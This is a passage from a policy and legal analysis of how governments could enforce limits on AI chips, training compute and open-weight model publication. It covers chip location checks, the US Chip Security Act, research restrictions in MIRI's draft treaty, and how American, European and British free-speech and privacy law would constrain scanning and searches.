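Governments could also require AI chips to show roughly where they are. In one design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 88 milliseconds to answer a server in Frankfurt, so it could not appear to be in Germany. But the smuggler could fake the location by extracting the secret key and using it on a computer in Frankfurt.

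The United States is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop exported chips from reaching China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version doesn't require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and their existing security practices can count towards compliance.

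Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips under the bill: inspections, statements from companies, and location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

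The Commerce Department would choose the method and have a year after the bill became law to impose it on chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits instead. The bill would also make chipmakers report credible information that someone had diverted their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

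In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, along with two others that would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

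Location checks would intrude little on people whose chips are in data centres, since the building's address is usually public. Checking a chip in a home computer would reveal roughly where its owner lives. Regulators could limit this intrusion by exempting consumer chips, checking rarely, and having the manufacturer confirm only that a chip was in a permitted country. Location checks would not show which model a chip was running, so they would help enforce a publication ban only by finding unregistered clusters.

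### How long would the limits last?

A fixed limit on hardware becomes less effective over time. Training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations each year, and running one takes less memory as developers learn to build smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones.

On the second trend, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, a fortieth of MIRI's limit. Epoch compared the models by benchmark scores and warned that developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the real delay is probably longer. If the pattern held and developers kept publishing, people could run models comparable to the best of July 2026 at home by the middle of 2027.

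These small models still take large clusters to train. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Sixteen H100s would need more than five years to do this, and a home computer with a third of an H100's capacity would need more than 250 years. Controls on chips can therefore stop someone from training the model, but they can't stop people from running it at home once its weights are public.

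Modifying a published model is easier than training one. The same home computer could perform 10^20 operations in about three and a half days, if the model fitted in its memory. That much computation is a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's proposed monitoring would start, but it may be enough to teach a small model a narrow skill or weaken its safeguards.

The limits would weaken more gradually as training requires less computing power. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to maintain the same protection.

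| Years from now | Equivalent limit in H100-equivalents | Roughly how many home computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 50 to 160 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 16 to 53 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 to 18 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2 to 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 or 2 |

After two years, the limit would cover a workstation with two H100s, the kind a university laboratory might buy. After about three and a half years, it would cover the more powerful home computers, and regulators would have to register machines people bought to play games. These figures don't include improvements in hardware, which would make this happen sooner.

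Regulators wouldn't have to follow this trend exactly. A government might tolerate a single home computer that reached the limit, because it could still take centuries to train a large model. The danger would come from someone who combined thousands of such computers, or from a discovery that made it possible to train models with far less computing power than the trend suggests.

### Slowing the trend by restricting research

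To address this, MIRI proposes limiting research that makes chips faster or reduces the computing power needed for training, including work on training across unmonitored sites. If this slowed the annual improvement in training efficiency from a factor of three to 1.5, and home computers didn't get faster, the limit on training would take 9 to 13 years to fall to what a single home computer can do, instead of about four.

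Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limits effective. They would allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. In their notes, they say the ban should cover more efficient ways to train or run general models, so it might forbid publishing a better way to compress a model like Kimi K3.

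This would avoid monitoring home computers by watching researchers more closely. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects or now worked in related fields. Governments could monitor where those people worked, and auditors could work inside selected organisations. The ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as laboratory work. In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI adds that researchers who move abroad to continue banned work should know they risk arrest. It would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states".

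This kind of monitoring would affect fewer people than searches of personal computers would. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. But useful ideas can come from outside that group. A student who found a more efficient way to train models on a gaming card could break the law by posting the method online, even if they had never worked for an AI company.

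US export controls on encryption, one of the precedents Scher and colleagues give, show how such a rule can go wrong. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption as a defence article and used arms-export rules to restrict its spread. People now rely on encryption to protect their messages, bank accounts and medical records.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They suggest narrow legal authority, public oversight and control by more than one country as safeguards. They also argue that continuing to develop AI carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close has much less reason to accept the restrictions.

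Even a strict research ban might not prevent a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 7.2 times more efficient. After another discovery of that size, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 2.2 to have the same effect. Regulators would then have to either start registering researchers' workstations or accept that unregistered machines could train more capable models.

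## How much monitoring would constitutional and human-rights law allow?

A company that wanted to publish its weights, or a person whose files the government had scanned, could challenge the ban in court. Judges would treat the publication ban mainly as a free-speech question and the searches that enforce it mainly as a privacy question. American and European law gives governments much more freedom to restrict a few large developers than to search everyone's files.

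### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A ban on publishing weights would work this way, so its legality depends heavily on whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech, but three appeals courts considered the question around 2000.

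Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused for both. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. As Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text a programmer writes, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly left open whether the First Amendment also protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although other courts often cite it.

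In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code does. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal over DeCSS, the Second Circuit upheld the order against posting the program, even though it was speech, because the order targeted what the program did to DVDs, not any idea it expressed.

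Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than any of these programs. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of weights. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run them. He accepts that the First Amendment might protect people's right to use AI models, but most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article by several legal scholars, adds that no human writes the weights.

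Other lawyers disagree. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group quoted in NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, argues that weights communicate information to a computer and that people have a protected interest in publishing them. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, told NTIA that the First Amendment might force it to narrow any limits on open models. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which data to train on and which guardrails to add.

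Barthold's argument is about a model's outputs, so it would be strongest against a law that dictated what models may output. Under a publication ban, the developer could still offer the same model, with the same editorial choices, as a hosted service. His argument would be stronger if the government also used its power over hosted services to cut people off, as it briefly did in June 2026.

In the newest appeals court ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute code for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state, and Defense Distributed, the group behind the Liberator pistol, sued. The group lost because it had not explained what its files expressed,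 even after the trial judge invited it to add detail. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code.

Under this approach, a company that posted weights for customers to run might lose, while a researcher who posted a model for others to study would have a better case. Defense Distributed wants a simpler rule. In an August 2026 petition, it asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and said the appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed, 2026). A ruling could settle much of the argument about weights.

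### How strict a test would the ban face?

If weights are speech, a court must still decide how strong the government's justification for restricting them has to be. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target what people say. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few survive. If a law restricts speech only as a side effect, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that doesn't restrict much more speech than that interest requires.

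The Lawfare article expected courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have stopped a developer from releasing the weights of some very large models unless it could reasonably rule out abilities such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The article predicted that the bill would easily survive that scrutiny, because it restricted weights for what they do. It compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. But the article said a court might strike down a version in which officials rejected safety certificates unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

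A ban based only on training computation would be harder to defend than SB 1047, because it would forbid publishing every model above 10^24 FLOP, including any that testers had found harmless. The government could reply that tests miss dangerous abilities and that nobody can recall a model after release. That reply might succeed, since intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive rule. A rule like MacCarthy's, which bans only models that fail a safety test, would be easier to defend.

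Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how the United States could require government approval before a developer releases a model. Scher also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, so he has an interest in finding a lawful route. He and Mark think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, partly because they read *Bernstein* as refusing protection to object code. Rozenshtein's account is more careful, since the court said only that it wasn't deciding whether object code is protected. Mark and Scher still advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models a high level of protection, and to write rules that would be upheld even then.

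Mark and Scher think the government could satisfy even strict scrutiny for some risks, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more convinced by the danger of AI helping with biological weapons than by the danger of losing control over AI, which may seem too abstract.

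A ban on publishing AI research would face a much tougher test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take the standard from that case to be "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. They found one case of a court blocking publication of nuclear secrets, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

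Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent lets the government block research over speculative risks, "even existential ones". MIRI's draft treaty would do so by banning the publication of more efficient training methods. An American court could therefore strike down parts of the treaty that keep its hardware limits effective, even if it upheld a ban on publishing weights.

### A licence with speech protections

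*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. If the courts later decided that they were, a system designed this way would be more likely to survive.

The Supreme Court developed such protections in cases about film censors and parade permits. Mark and Scher list four of them:

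- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can ask a court to review the decision.
- The government has to justify a refusal.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer might submit the model for testing and receive a decision within, say, 60 days. If the regulator refused permission, it would have to show a judge why the model was dangerous. This process would not require monitoring the public, because the developer would bring the model to the regulator.

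Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take a long time, and a regulator that missed its deadline might have to let the release go ahead. Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and they think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run such a system. MIRI's draft raises a different problem because inspectors from two countries would have to approve some training runs. An American judge could review an American inspector's refusal but couldn't order a Chinese inspector to approve the run.

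Reporting duties are easier to defend than a ban. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI had argued that the law forced it to speak. The judge thought the law probably regulated only commercial speech, by requiring facts that customers could use to choose a model. A duty to report large training runs confidentially to a regulator serves a different purpose, but it would also leave developers free to say whatever they liked.

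### What American police could search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. It allows a warrant only on "probable cause" and requires the warrant to describe the place officers will search and what they may seize (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (Reason, 2026) traces this rule to the founders' hatred of general warrants, which let officials search before they had a suspect. An order to scan every computer in the country for banned weights would closely resemble a general warrant.

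The government used to be able to obtain companies' records much more easily. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as the numbers they dial through a phone company. Applied strictly, this "third-party doctrine" would let the government collect a model-sharing site's download records without a warrant.

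The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for long-term records of where a suspect's phone had been. *Chatrie v. United States* extended this in June 2026 to a few hours of location data, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police looking for a bank robber had asked Google which phones had been near the bank. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

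EFF, a digital rights group that supported Chatrie, says in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (2026) that the Court treated records made by a phone's apps as the user's own, even when a company holds them. If this broad reading is right, conversations with a hosted model and files in private cloud storage should also have strong protection. A cloud company's list of who rents its chips reveals much less about a person's life, and the government might still be able to get it without a warrant.

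The search in *Chatrie* also resembles a search for weights because both start without a suspect. Police would ask a storage company for every customer who had a certain file, just as they asked Google for every phone in a certain place. The Court didn't decide whether a warrant for such a search can be valid. It left lower courts to decide whether the police had shown probable cause and been specific enough, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026).

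The government's best argument for scanning is an analogy to drug dogs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that having a dog sniff a car during a traffic stop isn't a search, because the sniff reveals only whether the car contains something illegal. An exact hash match is similar, since the software reports only banned files.

The comparison between scanning for banned models and using a drug-sniffing dog has limits. The Court held in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that bringing a drug dog to someone's front door is a search, and a computer at home is at least as private as a porch. A looser fingerprint test would also flag lawful models related to the banned one. And if lawmakers ban only publication, a private copy isn't contraband, so a scan that finds one reveals something legal. To use the drug-dog argument, a government would have to outlaw possession first.

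Making companies do the scanning wouldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment, because a company that searches on government orders can count as the government's agent. Congress was careful about this in the law on child abuse images, which requires American providers to report the images they find but says it doesn't require them to search for them.

Inspecting businesses is easier. Officials can often get an administrative warrant to check that a company follows the rules, even if they don't suspect it of breaking them. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A law on data centres could give owners that chance and still allow regular inspections.

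### Filtering and data retention in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act bars member states from imposing a general duty on hosts or internet providers to monitor what they store or transmit, or to actively look for illegal activity. Authorities can still order a host to remove a particular file, and a host that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability. A notice-and-removal rule for banned weights would fit this system well.

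The EU could amend the Act to make an exception for weights, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply. In *Scarlet v. SABAM* (2011), a Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The EU Court of Justice ruled against the filter because it would examine everybody's communications, might block lawful ones, and would burden the provider's business. The Court rejected a similar filter for a social network the following year.

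Later rulings permit narrower filters. In 2019 the Court allowed an order that made Facebook remove posts identical or equivalent to one a judge had found unlawful, provided Facebook didn't have to assess each post's legality itself. In 2022 it upheld a copyright law that in practice makes some platforms screen uploads, partly because they need only look for works that rights holders have identified. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require a public model-sharing site to compare uploads with an official list of fingerprints. The law would be harder to defend if the site had to decide for itself, in unclear cases, whether a model was an illegal derivative.

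Rules about keeping records matter too, because police might want to know who downloaded a model before the ban. In a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a state can't make telecom companies store everyone's traffic and location data just to fight crime. A state may require this for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body can review the decision.

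A government might use that exception for a very dangerous model. It would have to show a specific threat and keep renewing the order. These requirements partly address Hobson and Corry's worry about emergency powers that never end, but copies of a model can last for decades, so the government could keep finding reasons to renew the order.

The same group later challenged Hadopi, the French agency that warned file-sharers. In 2024 the Court let the agency keep matching internet addresses to names, provided that internet providers store the data in a way that prevents anyone from building a picture of a person's private life. In some cases an independent body must also approve the match first. European authorities could therefore probably identify people who share a banned model through a public torrent if they followed similar rules.

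A different court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, strongly protects encryption. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which also covers countries outside the EU, including Britain. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram said it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for all its users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to Strasbourg, and in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) the court found that forcing a company to weaken everyone's encryption was disproportionate. It also condemned the Russian rules that made companies store all users' messages.

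Supporters of client-side scanning, the method at the centre of the chat control dispute, could argue that it leaves encryption intact. The judges didn't decide that point, but scanning every user's private messages would affect innocent people in much the same way. The court doesn't forbid all mass surveillance, either. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk for national security if they have strong safeguards, although it found Britain's safeguards at the time inadequate.

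### Britain's investigatory powers

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, examines how British surveillance law would apply to criminals who use open-weight models. RUSI says most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, but open ones are easier to misuse. It urges the government to clarify how its powers apply before criminal use of open models becomes routine.

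Those powers come mainly from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and many of them work through a company. If a suspect uses a hosted model, investigators may be able to get records from the provider. If the suspect runs a model at home, no provider has the conversations, so the police have to seize the computer or hack it under an "equipment interference" warrant. A senior police officer can issue that warrant to investigate serious crime, but a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) normally has to approve it.

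The Act's definition of serious crime would limit the use of such warrants. An offence generally qualifies if an adult with no previous convictions could expect at least three years in prison for it, or if the conduct involves violence, large financial gain or many people acting together. Keeping one banned model out of curiosity might not meet that test. The police could get a warrant to hack a suspected bomb-maker's laptop, but they could not get one to hack every laptop that might contain a banned model.

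Intelligence agencies can also hack or intercept in bulk, but the main purpose must be to obtain communications or information relating to people overseas. The government can order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. In February 2025, after reports of such an order, Apple stopped offering new British customers its strongest encryption for online backups. These orders could weaken encryption for many people, although the Act requires ministers to consider whether an order is proportionate, and the Strasbourg court could review it.

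### The human-rights test at each enforcement point

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties, protects privacy and the right to "seek, receive and impart information" across borders. A state may restrict these rights if it passes a test that human-rights lawyers usually divide into parts:

- *Legality*: a public law says clearly what the state may do.
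- *Necessity*: the measure serves an aim such as national security or public safety, and nothing less intrusive would achieve it.
- *Proportionality*: the harm to people's rights isn't excessive compared with the benefit.

The test would give different results at each of the five enforcement points.

| Enforcement point | What the law would have to make clear | Necessity and proportionality | Likely result |
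|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The threshold, and how to appeal | Affects few companies directly, but users lose new open models | Passes with good evidence that the models are dangerous |
| Hosting platform | Which sites count as hosts, and what counts as a derivative | Checking public files intrudes little; searching private storage affects every customer | Passes for public files; probably fails for private ones |
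| Chips and data centres | Which clusters owners must register, and what inspectors may see | Mostly affects businesses; recording prompts exposes their customers | Passes for large clusters; doubtful for stored conversations |
| Network | Whose traffic officials may examine | Watching one public torrent targets people who share the file; inspecting all traffic affects everyone and can't read encrypted files | Targeted monitoring can pass; general inspection probably fails |
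| Personal device | When police may search | A search based on suspicion affects one person; a universal scan affects everyone and still misses copies | A warrant can pass; a universal scan almost certainly fails in ordinary times |

A government would find it especially hard to show that scanning every device was necessary. If the aim is to slow down companies, inspecting companies is less intrusive and works better. If the aim is to eliminate every copy, even a very thorough scan of everyone's files would probably miss some copies.

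The law could allow more monitoring if someone might use a single copy of a model's weights to kill millions. Proportionality depends on the size of the danger as well as the intrusion, and in that case even a measure that only reduced the number of attackers might save many lives. The Covenant also lets a state suspend some rights, including privacy and free expression, in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

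American law allows a similar exception. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks where police checked every car for drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly permit a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Human-rights law therefore prohibits mass searches for today's models more clearly than it would prohibit such searches in Bostrom's vulnerable world. A government would need evidence that it faced such a danger, but judges often defer to ministers on national security.

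### What a treaty can change

Signing a treaty doesn't free the US government from constitutional limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that the military couldn't try American civilians abroad without a jury, even though the government relied on an international agreement. *Boos v. Barry* (1988) applied the same principle to speech. Washington, DC had banned hostile signs near embassies, partly to meet the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats. The Court struck down the ban and said that an interest doesn't become compelling just because international law recognises it.

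Europe has a comparable rule. In 2008, the EU Court of Justice annulled EU measures that froze the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN Security Council had required states to freeze them, but the court held that the EU still had to respect his right to a hearing.

A treaty can give a government new practical options within these limits. If every large developer has to obey the same rule, a ban is more likely to work, which makes it easier to justify in court. The treaty's text can also accommodate each country's constitutional limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which happen at short notice, but lets the inspected state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection of an American site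 whose owner refused consent.

MIRI's draft would need a similar arrangement for its 24-hour challenge inspections. An American judge could issue a warrant within a day if the evidence were good, but might refuse if the requesting country offered only a vague suspicion. In that case, the United States would have to violate either the treaty or its own constitution.

Many countries have no court that could force such a choice. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Its constitution protects privacy of correspondence, with exceptions for national security and criminal investigations, but its courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution. Russia left the European Convention in 2022, before Podchasov won his case, so the ruling gave Telegram's Russian users little practical protection. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that people can't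 rely on its rights directly in American courts.

If a treaty required each state to eliminate private copies, countries with weak courts could comply by searching phones and computers. Countries with strong courts would fall behind and appear to be violating the treaty. The ban would also give a repressive government an internationally approved reason to search a dissident's laptop. A treaty that required states only to supervise developers, public hosts and large clusters would give such a government less of an excuse, and negotiators could add a clause forbidding general searches. That clause would be difficult to enforce, because other countries can easily see whether a public site in China still offers a banned model but have no comparable way to see what police do with seized phones.
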